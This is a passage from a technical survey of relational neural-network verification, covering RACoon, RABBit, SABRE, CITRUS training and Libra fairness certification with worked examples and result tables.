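At 90% confidence, it is about 28 percentage points for 20 images, 11 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger samples also tend to raise the certified accuracy, since one perturbation has to work against more images at once. With 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues found with 90% confidence that a digit classifier would be right more than 84.73% of the time under any shared perturbation of up to 6/255.

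### How RACoon tunes the bounds jointly

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately, so only the shared perturbation u links the network's runs on different images. RaVeN also links the runs at every neuron by bounding the differences between them, but these bounds work best for inputs that are close together, and two separate images are often far apart.

RACoon, the tool presented in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024), adjusts the slopes of the ReLU approximations for several runs at once, rather than tracking the differences between runs. α-CROWN tunes the slope α of each unstable ReLU's lower line to suit one run, which can be the wrong choice for a group of runs.

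For example, let u again lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and suppose the margins of two images are ReLU(u) − 0.02 and 0.05 − u. The lower bound on the first margin is αu − 0.02, with α between 0 and 1.

- For the first image alone, the best slope is α = 0. It gives a constant bound of −0.02, while any larger slope lets the bound fall further.
- With α = 0, the bounds at u = 0.1 are −0.02 and −0.05. Both are negative, so the verifier cannot rule out that both images fail.
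- With α = 1, the bounds are u − 0.02 and 0.05 − u. Their average is 0.015 for every u, so at least one image is always classified correctly.

Banerjee and Singh found the same effect on real images. For one pair of digits at ε = 0.12, separate tuning gave a bound of about −0.2. Combining the separately tuned bounds in a linear program raised it to −0.05, which was still too low for a proof. With joint tuning, they proved that no single perturbation makes the network misclassify both digits.

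#### Why any weighted average is sound

To tune the slopes for n images together, RACoon needs one number that measures how close it is to a proof. It gives each image a weight λᵢ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and takes the lowest value that the weighted average of the bounds can reach. With one bound aᵢ·u + bᵢ per image, this value is

G = (λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ) − ε·‖λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ‖₁

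where every aᵢ and bᵢ depends on the slopes for image i. The second term is small when the coefficients of different images cancel, which means that a perturbation harmful to one image helps another. In the first example, the two coefficients are 1 and −1. Equal weights cancel them completely and give G = 0.05, while putting all the weight on one image gives −0.05, the same as checking that image alone. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 on the first image is enough for a proof.

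If G is at least zero, no perturbation fools the network on all n images. For any given u, the largest bound is at least as high as the weighted average of the bounds. So if the average is at least zero, at least one bound is too, and that image's true margin is at least as high as its bound.

This argument gives a valid bound for any permitted weights and slopes, so RACoon can search for good values by gradient descent without having to find the best ones. A poor search only makes the bound weaker. RACoon takes 20 gradient steps, and after each step it moves any slope outside its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range.

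For fixed slopes, the best weights only give the value a linear program would find, so the weights alone do not improve precision. They are useful because G has a simple formula, which lets gradient descent adjust the slopes of all the images together.

With ten classes, each image has nine possible wrong classes, so four images have 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of wrong classes. RACoon tunes the slopes only for the combination that looks most likely to fail and reuses them for the other wrong classes. The reused slopes are still valid, though they may not be ideal.

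#### Choosing groups of images

There are more than a million ways to choose a group from 20 images, so RACoon tunes only some of them:

1. A single-run verifier checks each image. Images that pass need no further work, because they are correct under every perturbation. Dropping them loses no precision.
2. RACoon ranks the remaining images by how close they came to passing and keeps the best six.
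3. It tunes the slopes for every group of one to four of these six images, which makes 56 groups.
4. A MILP like that of Zeng and colleagues counts the errors among all the images that did not pass. It includes the original linear bounds and all the tuned ones.

The final program only adds constraints to the earlier method's, so its certified accuracy can never be lower. The program is also needed to turn facts about groups of images into a count of how many of the 20 can fail at once, because a proof that two particular images never fail together does not give that number.

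Pairs seem to provide most of the benefit. On one digit classifier, choosing from the best seven images instead of the best two raised certified accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5%, even when RACoon tuned only single images and pairs. Adding groups of three or four did not raise it further.

#### Results

Banerjee and Singh used sets of 20 images for digits and 10 for photographs, and averaged the results over ten random sets. The table gives certified accuracies in percent. For the results in the separate tuning column, α-CROWN tuned the slopes for each image individually before the MILP step.

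| Data and training | Parameters | ε | Images certified separately | Zeng and colleagues | Separate tuning with MILP | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 80,000 | 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Digits, certified (COLT) | 80,000 | 0.15 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 |
| Digits, certified (IBP) | 400,000 | 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Photographs, standard | 80,000 | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
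| Photographs, certified (IBP) | 60,000 | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Photographs, certified (IBP) | 2.2 million | 3/255 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Photographs, certified (DiffAI) | 2.5 million | 3/255 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

COLT, IBP and DiffAI are training methods that make a network easier to certify. RACoon outperforms the method of Zeng and colleagues by up to 22 percentage points, but part of the gain comes from tuning the slopes, which the earlier method did not do. Tuning the slopes separately for each run accounts for 13 of the 21 points gained on the network with 2.2 million parameters, but only 3.5 of the 16.5 gained on the digit classifier trained with COLT, where most of the gain comes from treating the runs together. On the largest network, tuning the slopes jointly was no better than tuning them separately.

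RACoon took between 2 and 12 seconds for each set of images in the table. RaVeN was much slower on a classifier similar in size to the largest one here, although the two papers' experiments aren't directly comparable. Neither RACoon nor the method of Zeng and colleagues can handle classifiers for large photographs, such as those in the ImageNet dataset. RACoon is also incomplete, and later tools can prove more by splitting the problem into cases.

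With so few images, the statistical step gives a guarantee for the population that is well below the figure certified on the sample. For the digit classifier with standard training, RACoon certified 54% on 20 images, which guarantees only 26.5% on the population, at 90% confidence. With 50 images, the guarantee rises to 34.4%. These guarantees cover only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation, because Banerjee and Singh excluded all others from their samples.

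### Worst-case Hamming distance

A shared perturbation can come from faulty equipment as well as from an attacker. *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh) gives the example of a faulty input device that distorts every image in the same way. Suppose such a device photographs a string of handwritten zeros and ones, and a network reads them one by one. The Hamming distance between the true string and the network's reading is the number of misread digits. For instance, reading 1011 as 1110 gives a distance of 2.

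Each misread digit adds 1 to the distance, so the worst case is k minus the smallest number of digits that the network reads correctly under any shared perturbation. The same program can therefore calculate it. For strings of 20 digits, Banerjee and Singh proved the following upper limits on the number of errors, again averaged over ten sets:

| Training | Parameters | ε | Digits checked separately | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
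|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80,000 | 0.10 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Certified (COLT) | 80,000 | 0.20 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Certified (IBP) | 60,000 | 0.14 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Certified (IBP) | 400,000 | 0.30 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

A limit of 16 errors in 20 digits is of little practical use, but a limit of 3 could be enough for an error-correcting code. The Hamming distance treats all positions alike. If the string represents a binary number, though, misreading 1000 as 0000 changes it by 8, while misreading it as 1001 changes it by only 1. In that case, the program can instead bound the difference between the true number and the number read.

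### Training a network for shared perturbations

The networks with the best certificates in these tests were trained to be certifiable. Such training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) because it is meant to protect each image against its own worst perturbation. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces CITRUS, a training method that protects only against perturbations that several images have in common.

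Their starting point is that a perturbation which fools the network on only one image does little harm as a universal attack. CITRUS therefore concentrates on perturbations that fool the network on at least two. Finding all of these would take too much computation, but any perturbation that fools the network on both image A and some other image is by definition harmful to that other image. To protect A, it is therefore enough to train on perturbations that are harmful to the others. For each small batch of images, CITRUS works as follows:

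1. It runs an attack on each image i to find a harmful perturbation vᵢ.
2. It adds each vᵢ to every other image in the batch, but not to image i itself.
3. It puts a small box around each of the resulting points, computes interval bounds for the box, and adjusts the weights to improve the bounds on the correct class.

A batch of five images produces 20 boxes, and the number grows with the square of the batch size. The small boxes cover only part of the harmful region, so training alone gives no guarantee. Xu and Singh certified the trained networks with RACoon, five images at a time, and averaged the results over the test set. This lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for every five images, which can only lower the result. The average is therefore also a lower bound on accuracy when a single perturbation applies to all the test images.

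The table compares CITRUS with IBP, SABR and TAPS, which train against a separate perturbation for each input. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against shared perturbations, in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
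| Digits | 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS had the highest clean accuracy in all five comparisons but the highest certified accuracy in only three, by small margins. Its main benefit is that it loses less clean accuracy for about the same certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 10.3 points higher than that of TAPS, and its certified accuracy was 1 point lower.

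Most of the difference comes from leaving out each image's own perturbation. When Xu and Singh restored these perturbations, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

Training against universal attacks without computing bounds keeps clean accuracy much higher. The best such method in the comparison reached 94.91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 was only 1.51%. The network may still resist most attacks, since loose bounds alone can make certified accuracy this low. Researchers continue to develop defences without certificates. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), for example, describes a way to repair a network obtained from someone else. It reports that universal perturbations make the entropy of the network's layers abnormally low, especially in deeper layers,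 and bases the repair on this.

CITRUS assumes that the attacker cannot adapt the perturbation to each image. That assumption is realistic for a sticker on a lens, but someone who uploads an altered image to a website can tailor the change to that image. Xu and Singh warn that a certificate for shared perturbations could give users a false sense of security in such cases.

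## How RABBit and SABRE split a relational problem into cases

RaVeN and RACoon bound all the runs once, and if the bounds are too loose, the answer stays "unknown" however much time remains. Single-run verifiers avoid this with branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) presented as a general framework that includes several earlier methods as special cases. Relational verifiers can split in different ways. TwoSafe splits the generators of its zonotopes. RABBit, introduced in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024), is built for perturbations shared by many images and splits individual ReLUs. Fukuda and colleagues' SABRE checks global robustness and splits on which of two runs has the larger value at a neuron.

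### Splitting ReLUs across several runs

Some properties require both case splits and joint bounds. Let the shared perturbation u be a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the margins of two images be

margin 1 = 0.04 − ReLU(u), margin 2 = u

The first image can fail at u = 0.1 and the second at u = −0.1, so a verifier that treats them separately cannot rule out a common failure, even if it splits every ReLU. RACoon's joint bounds cannot rule one out either. They replace the ReLU with the upper side of its triangle relaxation, (u + 0.1)/2, which has no adjustable slope. This gives margin 1 ≥ −0.01 − u/2. At u = −0.005, the bound on margin 1 is −0.0075 and margin 2 is −0.005, so both are negative.

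Splitting the ReLU at zero gives two cases:

- If u ≤ 0, margin 1 is 0.04.
- If u ≥ 0, margin 1 is 0.04 − u, so the average of the two margins is 0.02.

At least one margin is positive in both cases, so no single perturbation makes the network misclassify both images.

Suresh and colleagues call this combination strong bounding. For a group of n images, it works on a product network with n copies:

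1. It scores the unsplit ReLUs in all the copies and splits those with the highest scores. The scoring rule, BaBSR, comes from the 2019 framework and estimates how much each split would improve the bound.
2. In each case, it computes a linear bound on every image's margin. Each split restricts the input of one ReLU, and this restriction enters the bound as an extra term with an adjustable multiplier. α,β-CROWN does the same, and the β in its name stands for these multipliers.
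3. It takes 20 gradient steps to adjust the slopes, the multipliers and the weights of the images together. As in Banerjee and Singh's method, the aim is to raise the lowest value of the weighted average of the bounds.
4. If this value is at least zero in every case, no permitted perturbation fools the network on all n images.

### Splitting each run separately

Strong bounding can examine only a few cases per image, because the numbers of cases for different images multiply. If it splits four images equally, 10,000 cases in total allow only ten per image (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). A verifier that splits each image separately could examine 2,500 cases per image with the same effort.

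Strong bounding also does not show how many of 50 images can fail at once. A MILP can count the failures, but it needs linear bounds that hold for every u. Strong bounding produces a different set of bounds for each case, and a MILP containing them all would be too large to solve.

Suresh and colleagues therefore added another method, strong branching. It starts from the linear bounds a·u + b that RACoon has tuned for groups of images. It keeps the slope a and uses case splits only to raise the constant b. The best constant for a given slope is

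b = min over u of (margin(u) − a·u)

This formula contains only one image, so a single-run verifier can bound it from below. The MILP still receives one linear bound for each slope, no matter how many cases the verifier splits the problem into. The images remain related because RACoon chose the slopes jointly.

### Combining results from groups of images

RABBit uses both methods in turn:

1. It runs RACoon, which removes the images that pass on their own and supplies linear bounds for the rest.
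2. It selects the images that came closest to passing (up to 10 for photographs and 24 for digits) and applies strong branching to each. Some now pass on their own.
3. It applies strong bounding to groups of the remaining images until time runs out, starting with the groups for which RACoon's joint bound was highest.
4. It solves a MILP with all the results so far and keeps the best certified accuracy.

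The MILP has a variable zᵢ for each undecided image, which is 1 if the image is certainly correct and 0 otherwise. If strong bounding proves that the images in a group S never all fail together, RABBit adds the constraint that the zᵢ in S sum to at least 1. Several such constraints together can imply more than any one of them. For example, if RABBit proves that no two of three images fail together, then z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₃ are each at least 1, so at least two of the three images are always correct.

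### Results for shared perturbations

Suresh and colleagues tested sets of 50 images that the network classifies correctly when they are unperturbed. Each verifier had 50 minutes per set. The table gives certified accuracies in percent, averaged over ten sets. The "single-run" column shows the best result from five verifiers that treat the images separately.

| Data and training | ε | RACoon | Single-run | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
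|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, standard | 1/255 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| Photographs, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Photographs, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Photographs, DiffAI, 2.5 million parameters | 2/255 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Digits, standard | 0.07 | 60.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Digits, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
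| Digits, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

RABBit's certified accuracy is up to 30 percentage points higher than RACoon's, but at most 4.8 points higher than the best single-run verifier's. Most of the gain over RACoon therefore comes from splitting cases at all, which single-run verifiers already do. RACoon does not split, so it needs far less time.

The smaller gain over single-run verifiers does not depend on the time limit. On three photo classifiers, RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout the 50 minutes.

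RaVeN's constraints on every layer require too much computation for 50 images, so Suresh and colleagues compared it with RABBit on sets of five. For a digit classifier trained with DiffAI, RaVeN certified 66%, RACoon 63% and RABBit 82%. RABBit is still incomplete, and like other deterministic verifiers it does not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

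For global robustness, a verifier can also split the difference variables that Wang and colleagues placed at every hidden neuron. SABRE does this in the usual branch-and-bound loop. In each case, it bounds the output difference by solving linear programs that minimize and maximize it under RaVeN's constraints. To split a case, it chooses a neuron and creates one case where that neuron's difference variable Δa is ≥ 0 and one where it is ≤ 0.

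The split removes the error in the two lines that bound a ReLU's output difference. If Δa lies between l < 0 and u > 0, these lines allow Δz to reach u|l|/(u − l) at Δa = 0, where the outputs must be equal. Fixing the sign of Δa confines Δz to the range between 0 and Δa, which leaves one triangle in each case. When l = −u, the two triangles together have half the area of the region between the lines.

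The running example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the effect. For inputs at most 0.1 apart, the lines bound the output difference by 0.3. Only the second ReLU is unstable, so SABRE would split on the sign of Δa₂:

- If Δa₂ ≥ 0, then Δz₂ ≤ Δa₂. The output difference is at most Δa₁ + Δa₂ = 2Δx₁, which is at most 0.2.
- If Δa₂ ≤ 0, then Δz₂ ≤ 0. The output difference is at most Δa₁ = Δx₁ + Δx₂, which is also at most 0.2.

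One split therefore gives the true maximum.

Fukuda and colleagues compare the two kinds of split on their own toy network. Splitting an individual neuron bounds the output difference within [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting a difference variable gives [−0.067, 0.15]. The second interval presumably describes only one of the two cases. Exchanging the two runs turns one case into the other and reverses the sign of every difference, so the other case should give [−0.15, 0.067]. If so, one split would not be enough to prove any δ below 0.15, but for a δ of 0.1, for example, each case would have only the upper or the lower bound left to prove.

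Fukuda and colleagues know of no earlier relational verifier, apart from RABBit, that uses branch and bound. However, GROCET, a 2022 tool for global robustness, already split on the signs of differences. SABRE adds a method for choosing which difference to split.

### Scoring the candidates with the dual problem

This choice matters because SABRE solves linear programs for every case, which limits how many it can examine. On the problems it solved, it needed 24 to 116 cases on average, depending on the dataset. TwoSafe, whose bounds take less computation, can make more than 100,000 splits for a single proof.

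Trying every possible split would take too long, so SABRE estimates the benefit of each one from the dual of its linear program. The dual is a second optimisation problem, and any permitted solution to it gives a valid bound for the original. SABRE finds such a solution in a single pass from the output back to the inputs. The resulting bound is a sum in which each neuron has its own terms, so SABRE can estimate how splitting a neuron would change the total. BaBSR does the same for single runs.

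If the ReLU is unstable in both runs and remains so after the split, the score comes down to

|B| · u|l|/(u − l)

The backward pass supplies B, which measures how strongly the bound on the output depends on this neuron's difference. The fraction is the error of the lines at Δa = 0. SABRE therefore prioritizes neurons with a large error and a strong influence on the output. If the split makes the ReLU stable in one of the runs, the score also includes the resulting changes in the other terms. Computing the bounds already produces all the numbers needed, so each score takes constant time.

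In the running example, B is 1 and Δa₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The score is 0.2 · 0.2/0.4 = 0.1, which equals the improvement from 0.3 to 0.2. In general, the score is an estimate, because the split also changes the slopes of the lines and thus the terms for earlier layers.

### Why SABRE is incomplete

Once a verifier has split every unstable ReLU in both runs, the network is linear in each case and the bounds are exact. Fixing the sign of every difference does not make the bounds exact, because 0 ≤ Δz ≤ Δa still allows a range of values for Δz.

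For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x, so if two inputs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.1, their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. In the case Δx ≥ 0, the first ReLU's output can rise by up to Δx and the second's can fall by up to Δx. The linear program gives a bound of 0.2 because the separate triangles for each run are too loose to rule out both changes happening in full at once. The split therefore doesn't improve the bound, which was already 0.2, even though each ReLU had a score of 0.05. The input differences of both ReLUs now have a fixed sign, so SABRE has nothing left to split and can never prove a δ of 0.15. Splitting both ReLUs in each run would give the exact answer of 0.1.

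Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because difficult problems usually have more difference variables than SABRE can split in the available time. They suggest combining both kinds of split in future work, which would require a rule for when to switch between them.

### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on a collision-avoidance network (ACAS Xu) and four image classifiers. For ACAS Xu, ε was 0.1. The image problems covered only small regions. For digits and CIFAR photographs, each pixel could differ from a given image by at most 12/256. The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for digits and between 30 minutes and 2 hours for the others.

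Two methods in the comparison split individual ReLUs. DualIS chooses which ones to split using a score from SABRE's relational dual, while ClasIS uses the ordinary single-run score. Another variant splits differences at random. RaVeN always ran first, and the four columns on the right count only the additional problems each method solved.

| Network | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | DualIS | ClasIS | Random differences |
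|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 | 12 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 23 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 28 | 8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 | 24 | 9 |

SABRE solved 204 problems that RaVeN could not, which brings the total to 319 of 817. About 60% remained unsolved.

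The random variant helps separate the effect of splitting differences from the effect of the score. On ACAS Xu, random difference splits solved 44 problems, while carefully chosen individual splits solved at most 12, so the kind of split mattered more than the choice of neuron for this network. On photographs and traffic signs, random difference splits solved far fewer problems than either individual method, so SABRE's results there depend heavily on its score.

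Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove the property. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit classifier, SABRE proved it for some positive ε on many problems where no other method did. Its lead was less clear on other networks. On traffic signs, its largest ε was higher than that of ClasIS for five problems and lower for five others.

### Why individual splits did better on CIFAR

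On the CIFAR network, both individual methods beat SABRE overall, but the order reverses as ε grows:

| ε | SABRE | DualIS | ClasIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2/256 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| 3/256 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small ε leads to narrow ranges for the differences, so splitting them gains little. This agrees with the formula for the error of the lines, which shrinks with the range of the difference. However, the regions around the images grew along with ε, and the time limit rose from 30 minutes at 1/256 to two hours at 3/256. The numbers of solved problems are also small.

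This explanation does not account for the other image classifiers, where SABRE won overall. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable ReLUs. They report, without giving counts, that the CIFAR network has significantly more of them than the other convolutional networks, so each difference split brings only a small local improvement.

They do give counts for the test mentioned earlier, which varied how many input dimensions could change. The network is the same size as the fully connected digit classifier. Each row of the table covers 45 problems.

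| Share of inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs, average (of 2,068) | SABRE | DualIS | ClasIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 17.2 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| 1/4 | 36.0 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| 1/2 | 83.4 | 35 | 18 | 20 |
| All | 406.2 | 24 | 17 | 15 |

SABRE stayed ahead as the number of unstable ReLUs rose more than twentyfold, although its lead was smaller in the last row than in the two before it. So a large number of unstable ReLUs alone does not make individual splitting the better choice. The number could still matter when ε is small, but this test did not vary the two together.

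### The comparison with RABBit's strategy

Fukuda and colleagues could not run RABBit on these problems because it verifies a different property. As a substitute, they built ClasIS, which also splits individual ReLUs according to a BaBSR score. Comparing SABRE with ClasIS, and especially with DualIS, gives good evidence about which variables to split for global robustness when a tool can examine only a few dozen cases.

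The results do not show that SABRE is better than RABBit. ClasIS lacks RABBit's main contributions, which are the joint tuning of slopes, the strong branching and the MILP over groups of images. RABBit also computes its bounds by gradient descent on a GPU, and individual splits might do better in a tool that can bound many more cases in the same time.

The results also don't show that RABBit should split differences instead. When two images share a perturbation, the difference between them is fixed, so every difference variable in the first layer is constant and cannot be split. Differences in deeper layers can still be positive or negative, but their bounds tend to be loose when the images are far apart. Fukuda and colleagues did not test SABRE on shared perturbations.

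## Proving that an output ignores part of the input

Global robustness keeps two inputs close together, and a shared perturbation fixes the difference between them. Noninterference does neither, because a secret can take any permitted value in either run. In return, the public inputs are identical. With p for the public inputs and s for the secret ones, the requirement is

∀ p, s, s′ : N(p, s) = N(p, s′)

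Wurm reduces checking noninterference to checking whether two networks are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. The two copies of N in the product network share the public inputs p, but one receives the secrets s and the other a separate set s′. Each copy can be treated as a network that takes p, s and s′ but ignores either s or s′. The copies are equivalent exactly when N satisfies noninterference. Any tool that decides equivalence can therefore decide noninterference, although both problems are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

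Fixing s′ to one value, such as 0, makes the query smaller. If every secret gives the same output as 0, then all secrets give the same output. When outputs may differ by a tolerance δ, however, showing that every output is within δ of the output for 0 only guarantees that any two outputs are within 2δ of each other.

### A secret that cancels out

The following network has one public input p and one secret input s, both between −1 and 1:

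N(p, s) = ReLU(p) + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s

As in the example that SABRE could not solve, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s, so the last three terms cancel and N(p, s) = ReLU(p). The network satisfies noninterference, but several methods fail to prove it:

| Method | Conclusion about the three terms with s |
|---|---|
| Tracing connections | They may affect the output |
| Interval propagation | Their sum is between −2 and 2 |
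| Triangle relaxation | Their sum is between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Splitting on the sign of s | Their sum is 0 |

Tracing connections proves independence only if no path of non-zero weights leads from the secret to the output, and here there are three such paths. Interval bounds do not record that all three terms contain the same s. The triangles do, but they still have an error at s = 0.

Splitting removes this error. If s ≥ 0, the terms sum to s − 0 − s = 0. If s ≤ 0, they sum to 0 − (−s) − s = 0. One split is enough because it makes both ReLUs stable.

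Tracking the difference between two runs does not help either, because the secrets can be far apart. Exact noninterference is also harder to verify than noninterference within a tolerance, because the verifier must prove a bound of zero on the output difference, even though a bound of 0.001 might be enough for any practical user.

Floating-point rounding can still break the property in the deployed program. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and the program adds the terms from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic. The output is 10⁻⁹ when s = 0, but 0 when s = 1, because the sum of 10⁻⁹ and 1 rounds to 1.

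### Independence on part of the input space

When a network fails exact noninterference, a verifier can still show where the property holds. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, do this for classifiers with a sensitive input. Their example is a network with four ReLUs that approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, which is the sensitive input. Both inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1.

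The basic method works backwards from the outputs. It computes the set of inputs that lead to approval and the set that lead to denial, then discards the age from both. If an amount appears in both sets, age can change the decision for that amount. An exact calculation may have to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, which means 16 combinations here. The paper's tool, Libra, therefore begins with a cheap forward analysis:

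1. It bounds the neurons over the whole input space. All four ReLUs are unstable, but the user has allowed at most two.
2. It halves the range of amounts. Up to 0.5, only one ReLU is unstable, so this part is ready for the backward analysis.
3. It halves the upper part again. Between 0.5 and 0.75, two ReLUs are unstable, so this part is ready too. Above 0.75 there are still too many, and the user has ruled out parts narrower than 0.25, so Libra leaves this part out.
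4. It runs the backward analysis on the parts that are ready. Age has no effect on the decision for amounts below 0.54, but it can change the decision between 0.54 and 0.75.

Libra proves independence on 54% of the input space, finds dependence on 21% and leaves 25% undecided. It splits the space only along the public inputs, which are the same in both runs, so the two inputs of a pair always fall in the same part and no pair is missed.

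Urban and colleagues used German credit data to test whether Libra could detect bias that they had planted. They first made the data neutral by copying the same records for every age group, so that age carried no information about creditworthiness. In a second version, they gave bad credit ratings to some people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000. The networks had 17 inputs and 20 ReLUs, and Libra analysed the whole input space.

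For requests above €1,000, age could change the decision in a median of 6.6% of the input space for networks trained on neutral data and 23.4% for those trained on biased data. The median running time with the fastest forward analysis was 5 minutes for neutral data and 16 minutes for biased data, and the longest run took almost seven hours. The percentages are somewhat too high because Urban and colleagues measured the box around each biased region instead of the region itself.

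Even the least biased network trained on neutral data depended on age in 2.2% of the space, so removing a correlation from the training data was not enough to make the output independent of age. Training constrains the network only near the training records, and elsewhere the weights on age can have any effect.

Among networks that predict income from 23 inputs, coverage falls as size increases. The table gives the best coverage for each network within a 13-hour limit.

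| Hidden layers × neurons | ReLUs | Input space analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 100% | 56 min |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 99% | 74 min |
| 4 × 5 | 20 | 89% | Over 13 h |
| 4 × 10 | 40 | 37% | 11.5 h |
| 9 × 5 | 45 | 50% | 3.4 h |

The network with 45 ReLUs was easier to analyze than the one with 40 because its layers are narrower. In a narrow network, fixing the state of one ReLU tends to fix the states of more ReLUs in later layers. Urban and colleagues argue that the size of the input region matters more than the size of the network, and they trained networks with up to 1,280 hidden neurons. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* describes a later version of Libra that can combine several kinds of bounds in the forward analysis and search for good settings.

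### When public inputs reveal the secret

Noninterference compares applicants who differ only in the secret, but real applicants with different secrets often also differ in their public inputs. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have had a serious illness, and 80% of them have high debts, compared with 20% of the other applicants. A network that never receives the illness flag and gives low scores to all applicants with high debts, and only to them, satisfies noninterference. Yet anyone who sees a low score can infer an 80% chance of past illness. The certificate guarantees only that an observer who already knows the public inputs learns nothing more from the score.

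Urban and colleagues give ZIP code as an example of a proxy for race, and first name as a proxy for gender. A user who suspects such a proxy can declare it sensitive and run the analysis again. Finding proxies requires a separate study of the data, because the network's weights do not show how inputs correlate in the population. The analysis also cannot determine whether a dependence is legitimate. For example, a lender may have a lawful reason to consider age for large loans.

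Information can also leak through channels other than the output, such as running time. *Quantitative Static Timing Analysis* (2024) measures how much each program input can change the number of loop iterations, and its tool certified that code in a cryptographic library has no timing side channels. A standard feed-forward network performs the same operations for every input, but software that skips neurons with a value of zero may run faster for some secret inputs than for others.

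### How far an input can move the output

A user who accepts small effects can replace equality with the requirement |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ δ. *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) calls the smallest δ that works the Range of an input. It also defines Outcomes, the largest number of different outputs that changing the input can produce while the other inputs stay fixed. Exact noninterference means a Range of 0 or, equivalently, an Outcomes value of 1.

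The two measures can rank inputs differently. In one of the paper's examples, a program warns pilots about the risk of a landing on a scale from 0 to 3:

| | Low speed | Medium speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad angle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Good angle | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the angle can shift the risk by 3 but produces at most two different risk values. Changing the speed can produce three values but never shifts the risk by more than 2.

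The analysis extends work on unused inputs in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework*, which was meant to find programs that mistakenly ignore some of their data. It divides the possible outputs into ranges and works backwards from each, as Libra does from each class. It then discards the input of interest and checks which of the resulting regions overlap. This gives a sound upper bound on that input's effect on the output.

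When the angle could vary continuously from −4 to 4, the analysis gave a Range of 3 for both inputs. The program uses the absolute value of the angle, which bends at zero like a ReLU, and the analysis describes each region with a single convex shape. Splitting the angle at zero lowered the bound for speed to 2. Mazzucato and colleagues tested only ordinary programs and name neural networks as future work.

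A small Range guarantees similar treatment, but it does not hide the input. If the illness flag changes a score from 640 to 640.001, the lender treats the two applicants almost identically, but someone who knows the network and the public inputs can still read the flag from the last digit. Quantitative information flow, an older field of computer security, measures what such an observer learns, usually in bits. Here the observer learns the whole bit, however small the change in the score.

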